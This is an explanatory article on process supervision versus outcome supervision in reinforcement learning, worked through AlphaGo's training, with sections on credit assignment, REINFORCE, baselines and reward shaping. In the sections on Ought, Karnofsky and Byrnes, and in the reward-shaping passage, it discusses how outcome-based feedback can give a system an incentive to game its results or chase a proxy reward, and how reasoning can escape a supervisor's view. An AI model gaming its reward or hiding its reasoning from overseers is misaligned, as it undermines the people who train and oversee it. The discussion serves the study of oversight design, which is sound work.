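# Process supervision and outcome supervision in reinforcement learning, explained through AlphaGo

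## Go, AlphaGo and the basic terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates how things went, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. The designer has to decide what the number rates. Outcome supervision rates only the final result, while process supervision rates the individual steps that lead to it. Companies that train language models to reason now face this choice, but it is easier to study in a board game, where the steps are visible and the rules determine the result. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, is a suitable example because the London company used feedback on both moves and results to build it.

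### How Go works

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 intersections. Black plays first. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a stone, or a connected group of stones, and remove it from the board by occupying every empty point next to it along the lines. The aim is territory rather than captures. Under the Chinese rules, which DeepMind used for AlphaGo's matches and tests, each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board at the end and one for each empty intersection their stones enclose. White also gets 7.5 points, known as komi, to compensate for playing second, and the half point rules out a draw.

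The game ends when one player resigns or both pass in succession. Before then, a count of the points is a poor guide to who will win. In *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, Jang points out that a player may let the opponent capture some stones in order to take more elsewhere, and that Go has no local reward to mark a move as good. A white group that looks safe may turn out forty moves later to have no escape, and the area around it then goes to Black. Human players often stop long before the board is full because both can see how the rest would go. They agree on which stones cannot escape capture, then count. Programs cannot reach such an agreement, so their makers commonly use a variant called the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which play continues until a purely mechanical count gives the right winner.

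*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives the length of a game of Go as roughly 150 moves, with about 250 legal moves in each position. Its figures for chess are 80 and 35. The Go figures imply roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves, far too many for any computer to check. Actual games are often longer than 150 moves. The five formal games of AlphaGo's first match against a professional took between 165 and 272 moves, and Jang estimates 250 to 300 for a game that programs play out in full. A single win or loss therefore has to serve as feedback on a couple of hundred decisions.

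### The terms, with Go as the example

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. In Go, the situation is the board position and whose turn it is. A policy might give 40% to a move in one corner, 25% to a move that rescues a threatened group, and divide the rest among the other legal moves. The probability of action a in situation s is usually written p(a|s). AlphaGo's main policies are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training such a policy means changing its weights to shift the probabilities.

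A *step* is one unit of behaviour that somebody could judge separately. In Go, the natural step is a move. An *episode* is one complete run from start to result, which in Go is one game, from the empty board to a resignation or the final count.

The *reward* is the number that the program receives after a step. AlphaGo's designers set it to zero for every move before the end of the game, and then to +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. The *return* is the total of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Many designers make distant rewards count for less, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. AlphaGo used no discount, and every reward but the last is zero, so the return at any point in a game is the final result, which Silver and colleagues write as z. For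 the winner, the return is +1 at every move, even a blunder that nearly lost the game.

A *value function* is an estimate of the expected final result from a given position, on the assumption that both players go on choosing their moves by some particular policy p:

v(s) = E[z | s, p]

The E stands for the average over all the ways the game could continue. With wins at +1 and losses at −1, a winning chance of w corresponds to a value of 2w − 1, so a position from which a player wins 60% of the time has a value of 0.2 for that player. AlphaGo resigned when even its best move had a value below −0.8, or a winning chance below 10%. The value depends on the policy as well as on the stones. If a position can be won only by a long and difficult sequence of moves, it has a low value under a policy that seldom finds the sequence, even though a perfect player would win.

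The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same position. If Q(s,a) is the expected final result after action a in position s, the advantage is Q(s,a) − v(s). Suppose a position has a value of 0.2, and a move in the corner leads to a win in 70% of games, which makes its Q 0.4. Its advantage is +0.2. A move in the centre that leads to a win in half of all games has a Q of 0 and an advantage of −0.2. Subtracting v(s) separates the quality of the move from the quality of the position, so a player who is losing badly can play a move with a positive advantage and still be likely to lose.

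*Credit assignment* means working out which steps caused a good or bad result. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost his first formal game against AlphaGo by 2.5 points after 272 moves, 136 of them his own. We can't tell from the result which of his moves lost him the game, and there may have been several. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, explains that most games have rewards only in their final positions, so a learning program must carry the result back to earlier positions. The more steps there are between an action and the reward, the less reliable the reward is as a guide to that action. A program can compensate by averaging over many games, but playing them takes computation.

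*Self-play*, training a program on games against itself or its earlier versions, is the usual way to get so many games. The idea is much older than AlphaGo. As Plaat recounts, the computer scientist Gerald Tesauro first wrote a backgammon program, Neurogammon, that learned from an expert's evaluation of each position. His next program, TD-Gammon, started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. It reached about the same level as Neurogammon, that of an intermediate human player. In 1992, with some hand-written features and a simple search added, it played at the level of the world's best.

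### The parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo combined learning from people with self-play. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server. On positions held out of training, the network's first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

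The team then copied this network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training adjusted the copy's weights to make its moves from won games more probable and its moves from lost games less probable. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

The team next trained a value network, which takes a position as input and outputs one number, the expected result. They generated 30 million games of self-play, took one position from each, and adjusted the network until its output was close to the game's actual result. Another way to judge a position is to let a policy play it out to the end many times and count the wins. Silver and colleagues found that one pass through the value network was nearly as accurate as doing this with their improved policy, and used a fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

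None of these networks searches through future moves. AlphaGo did that with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, mostly the promising ones. Each pass of the search started from the current position and followed the continuations explored so far. At every point it favored moves that had turned out well in earlier passes, with a bonus for moves that had a high probability under the policy network and few visits. When the pass reached the end of the explored continuation, the value network estimated the value of the position, and a much faster and cruder policy played the game out from there. AlphaGo took the mean of the estimate and the game's result, and used it to update the running average of every move along the path. When its time was up, it played the move it had visited most often.

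The policy network narrows the search to a few plausible moves, and the value network means the program doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game. The crude playouts also helped. A version that averaged the value network's estimates with the playout results won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them.

Surprisingly, the network trained on human games was better at suggesting moves inside the search than the self-play network, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on results concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, did better when the team built it from the self-play network. In the version they describe, the search ran only while AlphaGo was playing a game, and the networks did not learn from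 it.

### The matches and the later programs

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Its first human opponent under match conditions was Fan Hui, a second-dan professional (the professional ranks run from one to nine). They played in London from 5 to 9 October 2015, and AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0. No program had beaten a professional before on the full board without a handicap, and many had thought this was at least ten years away. They also played five informal games that week with much less thinking time, and Fan Hui won two. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

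Lee Sedol was a far stronger opponent. He had held the rank of ninth dan since 2003 and had won 18 international titles, and Plaat counts him among the four best players of the time. AlphaGo played him in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37, which many spectators at first took for a mistake.

Each of DeepMind's later programs worked without something the previous one had needed. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started from random play, and its policy network learned to match the move probabilities that its own search produced. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with no knowledge of any of them beyond the rules.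 MuZero learned without the rules too, by building its own model of how a game unfolds and using that model to search.

### A language model in the same terms

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. An episode runs from the question to the final answer. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, each line of reasoning can count as a step, and the answer is the result.

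A model asked to multiply 17 by 24 might write three lines, saying that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 58, and that the two add up to 398, which it gives as its answer. The correct answer is 408, so if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the return is 0 for all three lines, even though only the second contains an error. A good value function, which here estimates the chance of ending with the right answer, would be high after the first line and drop sharply after the second, so the second line would have a negative advantage. Identifying that line is credit assignment, as is finding the move that lost a game of Go.

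Episodes can be far longer for a language model than in Go. A game of Go takes a few hundred moves, while Dwarkesh Podcast describes single attempts at a problem that run to more than 100,000 tokens, any of which might have mattered to the answer. The rules of Go also determine what a move is, but whoever trains a language model has to decide whether a step ends at a line break, at the end of an argument, or after every token.

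## What process supervision and outcome supervision mean

Outcome supervision is feedback only on the final result of an episode, such as who won a game of Go, while process supervision is feedback on the individual steps, such as each move. Researchers differ on what the person or system judging the steps may take into account. Some require only that each step gets its own feedback, while others also require that the feedback doesn't depend on how the steps turned out.

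### The definition in symbols

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study how much data a program needs under each kind of feedback, and their definition is exact enough to try out on Go. An episode has T steps. At step t the program is in situation s_t and takes action a_t, and a reward function r gives that action the number r_t = r(s_t, a_t). Under process supervision, the program learns from the record

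(s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_T, a_T, r_T)

Under outcome supervision, it learns from

(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T, R), where R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Both records list the same situations and actions, but one contains all T rewards and the other only their total. The individual rewards generally can't be worked out from the total. If each sound step earns 1 and each faulty step 0, someone who sees a total of 2 for a three-step episode can tell that one step was faulty, but not which one. Jia and colleagues describe this as a difference in temporal resolution. They also prove that, under certain conditions, having only the total makes learning harder only by a factor that grows polynomially with T.

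The definition doesn't specify what the number for a step should measure. The model that multiplied 17 by 24 in three lines got the second line wrong, then added its two partial products correctly. A judge who considers each line by itself would mark the lines right, wrong, right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people find the first major mistake in a solution, and labelled that step and all later ones incorrect. They would label these lines right, wrong, wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stopped labelling at the first mistake, so they would mark the first line right and the second wrong, and leave the third unlabelled.

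The choice makes little difference in arithmetic, because any steps the model builds on a mistake are useless until it goes back and corrects the mistake. In Go, however, a player who makes a mistake can regain the advantage if the opponent makes one too. A judge of Go moves therefore has to rate each move in the position the player faced, regardless of earlier mistakes.

### Why this is not enough for Go

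AlphaGo's reward was zero until the end of the game. (Jia and colleagues keep all rewards between 0 and 1, but one can fit Go to that by counting a loss as 0 instead of −1.) With z for the result, the process record of a game is

(s₁, a₁, 0, s₂, a₂, 0, …, s_T, a_T, z)

and the outcome record is the same list without the zeros. Anyone who knows the rules can fill in the zeros, so the two records contain exactly the same information. By the formal definition a program that receives the game's own reward move by move is under process supervision, yet it learns nothing about its moves that the final result would not have shown.

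Useful feedback on moves therefore has to come from somewhere other than the game's reward. A judge can rate the move, or a computation can estimate how it changed the chance of winning. A judge has to understand the task, and is slow. Uesato and colleagues use chip design as an example. The power consumption and area of a finished layout are enough for outcome feedback, but only someone with detailed knowledge of layouts could rate the decisions that led to it. Plenty of people know Go well enough to judge moves, but the 30 million games that DeepMind generated to train AlphaGo's value network contain about six billion moves, assuming 200 per game. An expert who marked one move every ten seconds without a break would need about 1,900 years to mark them all.

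A program could label all six billion moves, but it would have to compute the labels from some data. AlphaGo's value network learned its estimates from the results of games. So a program can receive feedback on every move even if all of that feedback comes from wins and losses.

### Two separate questions

This means that there are two things to ask about any kind of feedback: when it arrives, and whether it depends on observed results. "When" is a little misleading, because what matters is whether the feedback applies to a single step or to the whole episode. An expert who goes through a game the next day and marks each move is still giving feedback on steps. "Observed results" are what actually happened after such moves, in this game or in others. The two questions have four combinations of answers:

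| | Depends on observed results | Does not depend on observed results |
|---|---|---|
| **One judgement for the whole game** | The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. | A teacher reads the record of the game with the result covered up, and gives Black's play a single mark. |
| **One judgement for each move** | Each move gets the change in Black's estimated chance of winning, where the estimate comes from the results of many games. | An expert marks each move good or bad from the position alone, without looking at how the game went on. |

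The change in winning chance is *outcome-derived step feedback*, which is calculated from the results of steps like the one being judged. The expert's marks are *independent step feedback*, which comes from a judge who does not use the step's observed results. Both are process supervision in the sense that each step gets its own judgement.

The teacher's single mark has no settled name. Jia and colleagues count ratings of the overall quality of a model's reasoning as outcome supervision, and they treat a person's choice between two complete answers as an extension of it. In one comparison, Lightman and colleagues use a model they trained to judge steps to label whole solutions as correct or incorrect. They also call this outcome supervision, although nobody checks the final answer.

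To see which column a piece of feedback belongs in, suppose the program that counts the points had a bug and always gave Black ten points too many. Some close games would go to the wrong player, which would change their +1 and −1 labels. The estimated winning chances come from those labels, so they would change too, and every position would look better for Black than it is. The teacher and the expert would still write the same feedback.

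In practice independence is a matter of degree. An expert's opinions come from years of play, and she knows how most of her own games ended, but her marks are independent because she doesn't consult what happened after the particular moves she is judging. If she knows who won, she may look for the loser's mistake. Labellers for Lightman and colleagues had the correct final answer, and those for Uesato and colleagues had a full reference solution, so both groups could see that a solution had failed before they judged any of its steps. Uesato and colleagues also defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second part of the definition concerns the results a step makes possible, which a judge can consider without seeing the actual result.

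Outcome supervision can also provide a number at every step. Uesato and colleagues trained one of their reward models (networks that learn to predict a judge's score) with a label after each step of a solution, but the label only recorded whether the final answer was right, so every step in a solution had the same label. They call this model outcome-supervised.

### Three moves from one game

Suppose Black wins a game in which only three of its moves, 41, 43 and 45, changed its estimated chance of winning. Move 41 raised the estimate from 0.50 to 0.52. Move 43 was a mistake and lowered it from 0.52 to 0.37. White then made a worse mistake, which brought Black back up to 0.60, and move 45 raised the estimate to 0.63. White's later replies account for the rest of the way to 1. The three moves would get these labels:

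| Black's move | Chance of winning before and after | Outcome supervision | Change in estimated chance | Expert's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.50 → 0.52 | +1 | +0.02 | good |
| 43 | 0.52 → 0.37 | +1 | −0.15 | bad |
| 45 | 0.60 → 0.63 | +1 | +0.03 | good |

A program that learns from the +1 labels will play all three moves more often, including the one that nearly made Black lose. Training on many games corrects this, since moves like 43 lead to more losses than wins, but nothing in this one game shows that move 43 was bad.

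The changes over the whole game must add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.50 and 1. Black's own moves contributed 0.02 − 0.15 + 0.03 = −0.10. White's replies contributed the other 0.60, of which 0.23 came from the mistake after move 43. Black won because White played worse, but outcome supervision credits Black's moves for the win.

If the estimates are accurate, the change at a move is its advantage on a different scale. A drop of 0.15 in the chance of winning is an advantage of −0.30 when a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. The estimates assume that Black keeps playing by its usual policy, so the +0.02 for move 41 means that the move was slightly better than what Black would play on average in that position, but not necessarily the best one available. If the estimates assumed perfect play instead, no move, including 41 and 45, could get more than 0, because the value of a position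 would already include the best move.

The expert agrees with the estimates about which moves were good, but her marks are coarser. Move 43 lost five times as much as move 45 gained, which the marks "bad" and "good" don't show. In other cases, she may disagree with the estimates about whether a move is good. If Black is well ahead and plays a safe move that gives up two points of territory but removes White's last chance of complicating the game, Black's estimated chance of winning goes up. An expert who judges moves by the territory they secure would mark the move as bad.

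If Black had resigned by accident on the last move, all three labels under outcome supervision would have been −1. The other labels would have stayed the same, because the estimates came from other games and already existed when Black played the moves. Feedback that "depends on observed results" can therefore depend on how this game ended or on how thousands of earlier games ended. The estimates are the second kind, so they are far less noisy than a single win or loss, but they still summarize who won.

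### How the terms came into use

In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun published *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* on the website of Ought, the organisation where they were building Elicit, an AI research assistant. They wrote that the post contained almost no new ideas, and credited any new ones mostly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, the lead author of the DeepMind paper that came out later that year.

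Stuhlmüller and Byun place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At the process-based end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. At the outcome-based end, they train the whole system at once to produce good final results. For example, an outcome-based adviser on business decisions learns from business returns which actions look good in hindsight, while a process-based adviser learns to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor before anyone knows how they will turn out. In another of their examples, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. The telescope had never been deployed before, so they had no earlier results to learn from.

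Ought's examples show that it uses "process" to mean independence from results. The clearest example is MuZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without being given the rules, which Ought classes as outcome-based. MuZero gets feedback on every move, since its policy learns to match the move probabilities that its own search produces, so it would count as process-supervised if the term only meant feedback on each step. Ought classes it as outcome-based because DeepMind trained all of its networks together to maximise the expected reward. One of these networks predicts the next state of the game and looks like a model of the world, but training only has to make it useful for finding good moves, and people may not be able to interpret its states at all.

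Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most systems to fall somewhere between pure process supervision and pure outcome supervision. They suggest a business adviser that imitates decisions people made before knowing how they would turn out, but uses predictions of long-term results to choose between options that look equally good. AlphaGo's search similarly used estimates of the game's result to choose among humanlike moves.

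Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up the idea in August 2022 in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022). He describes a process-based system that produces a plan for achieving some goal. People reward the system if the plan makes sense and looks good to them, and rarely or never for how well it works in practice. A single mark for a fifty-page plan would fit this description, as long as the reader gives it before anyone carries out the plan. So he too means independence from results, and hardly cares about timing in the sense of one judgement per step.

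The two accounts still differ in what they restrict. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, came to understand Karnofsky's version through a 7,000-word exchange of comments with him. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes (2023) concludes that this version forbids any training signal that depends on real actions and their consequences. An auditor rates a proposed step before anyone executes it, and the rating changes only the behaviour that produced that step. The system may think for five hours in a way that nobody can follow, provided it has no contact with the outside world during that time. As Byrnes reads them, Stuhlmüller and Byun instead rely on limiting how much a system can work out in ways that people can't inspect. Since 2025, Karnofsky's version has also been called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

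Uesato and his colleagues brought the terms into experimental work in November 2022. Their basic definition is about timing. Outcome-based approaches supervise the final result, while process-based approaches supervise each step, including the last step that gives the answer. Later in the paper they add the other meaning, noting that a person who evaluates intermediate steps might judge the steps themselves or defer to an evaluation of the outcomes they led to. They therefore say that feedback on intermediate steps, which others call strong supervision, can be either process-based or outcome-based. They describe feedback that cannot depend directly on outcomes as a particularly pure version of the process-based kind. So one can't always classify a system by reading its training code, because a file of marks for moves has the same format whether an expert wrote the marks from the positions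 or looked up who won first.

At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues define process supervision as feedback for each intermediate reasoning step, which again is a matter of timing. Their explanation of why it should work also concerns timing, since labels for each step show exactly where a solution went wrong, whereas a program given only a label for the final answer has to locate the error itself. But their safety argument, for which they cite Stuhlmüller and Byun, is that process supervision rewards good reasoning directly instead of using outcomes as a proxy for it. That argument requires the feedback to be independent of outcomes. The people who labelled their data were judging the reasoning, so their feedback largely fits both meanings. If a program instead rates each step by how often it leads to the right answer, the feedback still covers every step but is no longer independent of outcomes.

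Several research groups have since done that, and Jia and colleagues call the result "automated process supervision derived from outcome supervision". The phrase makes sense if process supervision means feedback on each step, but for Stuhlmüller and Byun it would be close to a contradiction. So when a paper reports a benefit from process supervision, it helps to know where the labels came from. More detailed feedback could explain faster learning however the labels were made, but a claim that the system has no incentive to game its results holds only if the labels don't come from those results.

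Byrnes has a further objection, which applies to every version. Suppose a system thinks, writes down a proposed step, thinks again and writes down another. The written steps look like a process, but each is also the outcome of thinking that nobody saw. He writes that calling this process-based is "almost a shell game". Likewise, an expert who marks AlphaGo's moves supervises the process by which it plays a game, but each move is the outcome of a search through thousands of positions that she never looks at. To supervise that search as a process, she would have to judge which continuations it explored. Whether feedback is on a process or an outcome therefore depends on what counts as a step, and in both Go and language, steps can be defined at more than one level.

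### Imitation

AlphaGo's first network was trained to predict the move a person had played in each position, regardless of what happened later in the game. Imitation therefore gives the learner a target at every step and doesn't depend on the results of its own moves. Uesato and colleagues classify training a model to reproduce human-written solutions as process-based. Imitation still differs from feedback in the narrower sense, in which somebody judges what the learner itself did.

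In imitation, the learner adjusts its weights to maximise the sum of log p(a_t|s_t), where a_t is the action a person took on reaching situation s_t. Suppose two moves are equally good, and the human player chose the one on the left. To make that move more probable, the learner has to make the others less probable, including the one on the right. An expert judging the learner's own games could mark both as good. She could also approve a strong move she wouldn't have found herself, because recognising a good move is often easier than thinking of one. And she would see the positions the learner gets into through its own mistakes. Strong players seldom reach such positions, so records of their games contain few examples of how to play them.

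Imitation can also depend on results. A programmer might train a network to copy only the moves of players who won. The network would still be copying human moves, but the results of the games would determine which ones. Uesato and colleagues point out that there is no sharp line between reinforcement learning and imitating only the reasoning that led to highly rated results.

The distinction also depends on what counts as a step. *Process Oversight*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, contrasts ordinary imitation with a method called procedural cloning. In ordinary imitation, a program learning to navigate a maze copies the expert's turns. In procedural cloning, it also learns to produce, before each move, the intermediate steps of the search that the expert used to choose the turn. By that standard, AlphaGo's first network copied only the outcomes of human thinking, because the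 game records contain the moves players chose but not the sequences of moves they considered and rejected.

### Reward shaping

The same chapter compares process supervision to reward shaping, in which a designer adds small artificial rewards along the way to help a program learn faster. In Go, the designer might add 1 to the program's reward for every stone it captures and subtract 1 for every stone it loses. The program then gets feedback long before the game ends, but the added rewards can also change what it learns to do. A program that loses the game while capturing five more stones than its opponent gets −1 + 5 = 4, which is more than the 1 it gets for winning with equal captures.

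In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which artificial rewards avoid this problem. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and for a step from situation s to situation s′ add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without a discount, as in AlphaGo, the added rewards for a whole episode come to

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(s_T)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₁)

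because every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, the total is −Φ(s₁), which is the same however the program plays. Whichever policy was best before is therefore still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that added rewards of any other form will change the best policy in some environment. For the captured stones, Φ would be the program's captures minus its opponent's, and setting it to zero at the end means that the program has to give back on the last move everything it earned from captures. It then gains nothing overall by chasing stones.

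The estimated chance of winning can also serve as Φ. The rewards are then close to the value changes in the three-move example, but they include the effect of White's reply. The label for move 43 was −0.15. White then made a mistake, and the estimate was 0.60 by Black's next turn, so shaping would reward the move with 0.60 − 0.52 = +0.08. If the estimates are accurate, White's good and bad replies to such a move balance out, and the shaping reward averages −0.15 over many games. As the textbook describes, step feedback derived from outcomes in this way helps the program learn sooner without changing what counts as good play.

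An expert's marks don't carry that guarantee. If a program gets 1 for each move she calls good and is trained to maximise its total, it scores more by winning in 300 moves than in 200, so it has an incentive to drag the game out with safe, sensible moves. A designer could prevent this by averaging the marks, but the program would still be optimising for the expert's approval, and a winning move that looked ugly to her would count against it. Sometimes this is what the designer wants. A maths teacher who takes marks off a right answer for a wrong line in the working does so because she thinks an answer reached that way deserves a lower mark, not to help the student reach the same answer sooner.

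## Training on wins and losses alone

After training a network to predict human moves, DeepMind trained a copy of it on the results of games the copy played. Every move the copy made in a game got the same label, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so this part of AlphaGo's training comes closest to pure outcome supervision.

### One training step

The network played against earlier versions of itself, chosen from a pool. Silver and colleagues added the current version to the pool every 500 training steps. They varied the opponents to keep the network from learning tricks that only worked against its latest self. Both sides picked their moves at random, using the probabilities from their policies.

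When the game ended, the program recorded the result z and went back through the moves. For a move a in position s, it changed the network's weights, written ρ, by

Δρ = α · z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where α is a small step size. The last factor is the gradient of the move's log-probability, which gives, for each weight, how fast log p(a|s) rises as that weight increases. After a win, the update therefore makes the move more probable. After a loss, z is −1 and the same update makes it less probable. DeepMind added up these changes over all the moves in a batch of 128 games, divided by 128, and changed the weights once.

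A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The network computes these by giving each move a raw score, taking the exponential of each score, and dividing by the total. For simplicity, let training adjust the raw scores directly. If the network plays B, the gradient of log p(B) is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 for B's own score, −0.50 for A's and −0.20 for C's. With a step size of 0.1, one game changes the probabilities as follows:

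| Move | Before | After a win with B | After a loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.479 | 0.521 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.324 | 0.277 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.202 |

The rule uses the logarithm because the network plays some moves much more often than others. A move with a probability of 50% comes up fifty times as often as one with 1%, and would get fifty times as many updates even if it were no better. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and the division cancels this advantage. It follows that the average update points in the direction that raises the expected result fastest:

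∂E[z]/∂ρ = E[ z · Σₜ ∂ log p(aₜ|sₜ)/∂ρ ]

The sum runs over the network's own moves. The opponent's moves affect z, but their probabilities don't depend on ρ, so they drop out. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE, one of a family called policy gradient methods. It needs no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Over enough games it credits the right moves, but the update from a single game can shift the probabilities of nearly all that game's moves in the wrong direction.

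### How much stronger the network became

The team ran 10,000 batches, or 1.28 million games, in one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). Training the original network on human moves had taken about three weeks on the same number of GPUs.

On the rating scale that Silver and colleagues use, a 79% winning rate corresponds to a gap of 230 points, or about one amateur rank. The new network won just over 80% of its games against the one trained on human games, so a day of training on results had improved it by roughly one rank.

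The 80% win rate in direct play is a better measure of what this stage added than the results against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. Silver and colleagues report that the new network, without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulated games for each move. The best earlier network, trained only to predict human moves, had won 11%. Most of that difference probably doesn't come from training on results, because AlphaGo's human-trained network was already far better than its predecessors. In a separate tournament, the human-trained network won 55% of its games against Pachi, also without search, although Pachi was running 400,000 simulations per move. Because Pachi's settings differed, subtracting 55 from 85 doesn't give the gain from training on results either.

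### Why the feedback is noisy

In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Eric Jang gives an example of how little one can learn about the moves from a game's result. Two equally good players, A and B, play 100 games of 300 moves each, and A wins 51 to 49. In one of its wins, A happens to try a better move than usual at a critical moment. In the other 99 games, both play as they always do. A then trains on its wins by making the moves it played in them more probable.

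If half of the moves in each game are A's, training on A's 51 wins reinforces 51 × 150 = 7,650 moves, only one of which was an improvement. Jang would ideally train on that move alone and discard the rest, but the results don't show which one it was. AlphaGo's rule would also use A's 49 losses and make another 7,350 moves less probable, although A played no worse than usual in those games.

The score doesn't even show that A played better. Luck alone produces a score of 51–49 or wider in about 92% of 100-game matches between equal players. If a change in A's play raised its chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the difference would take about 10,000 games to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance.

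The method works anyway because the errors tend to cancel. Ordinary moves appear in wins about as often as in losses, so the updates that make them more likely and less likely roughly balance. Good moves appear slightly more often in wins, and the network learns from this small surplus. Jang grants that the useful signal starts to show with millions of games.

### How the noise grows with the length of the game

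Longer games make the problem worse, by an amount we can calculate. Let xₜ be the gradient of the log-probability of move t with respect to a single weight. Before the network chooses its move, the expected value of xₜ is zero. In the example above, the gradient with respect to B's score is 0.70 when the network plays B, which happens 30% of the time, and −0.30 otherwise, so the average is 0.3 × 0.70 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0. This holds for any policy because its probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one must lower others.

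The update from a game with T moves by the network is

g = z · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T)

Suppose that none of these moves affects the result. Then the average of g is zero, and whatever the network learns from one game is noise. The size of the noise is the variance of g, which equals the average of g² because the mean is zero. Since z is +1 or −1, z² is always 1, so g² is the square of the sum of the xₜ. Expanding that square gives T terms of the form xₜ² and T(T − 1) products of x values from two different moves. The products average to zero, because the network samples each move afresh and the expected value of the later x is zero whatever the earlier one was. Only the T squared terms remain, so if the moves have gradients of similar size, the variance is about T times that of a single move.

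If only one of the T moves affects the result, a learner told which one can update on that move alone, with the variance of a single move. A learner given only the result gets the same useful signal with about T times the variance, so it needs about T times as many games to average out the noise. For a player who makes 150 moves in a game, that means about 150 times as many games.

Jang says that the variance includes a term that grows with the square of T, because his formula allows a reward after every step. If each step brings its own random reward, the variance of the total reward grows with T, as does the variance of the sum of the gradients. The update multiplies the total reward by that sum, which produces the squared term. A game of Go has only one reward of fixed size, so the variance grows in proportion to T.

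### Subtracting a baseline

The usual remedy is to subtract from the result what one would have expected it to be. If a player is almost certain to win, winning reveals little about its next move and should change little. The update for each move becomes

Δρ = α · (z − b(s)) · ∂ log p(a|s)/∂ρ

where b(s), the *baseline*, may depend on the position but not on the move chosen in it. Because the gradient averages to zero in every position, b(s) times the gradient does too. A baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged, even if it is a poor guess, and a good guess makes the individual updates less noisy.

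A natural choice is the value v(s), the expected result from that position. If v(s) is accurate, the numbers are:

| Chance of winning | v(s) | Label after a win | Label after a loss | Average squared label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.8 | +0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.98 | +0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |

Without a baseline, the average squared label is 1 in every row. Subtracting the baseline reduces this average by 96% when the chance of winning is 99%, but doesn't reduce it when the position is even.

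This limits what a baseline can do for Jang's player. Suppose the game was even until A played its good move, which made A almost certain to win. A's later moves correctly get labels close to zero. But the good move and all of A's moves before it still get about +1, because the expected result before each of them was 0 and A went on to win. Separating the good move from the earlier ones also requires an estimate of how much each move changed the chance of winning.

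Silver and colleagues trained their policy network twice. The first time, they set the baseline to zero because they had no value network yet. The second time, they used the value network's estimates as the baseline and got "a small performance boost", for which they give no figure. The gain may have been small because a baseline helps least when the game is close, which is when the choice of move matters most.

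### What training on results offers in return

The main advantage of training on results is that nobody has to understand Go to label a game. A short program can do it by counting stones and enclosed points, whether the players are beginners or stronger than any human. DeepMind could therefore generate as many labelled games as its computers could play.

Training on results also ignores style. Silver and colleagues explain that the self-play stage adjusts the network "towards the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". A network that predicts human moves scores well by reproducing common human mistakes. Training on results penalises those mistakes if the opponent is good enough to exploit them.

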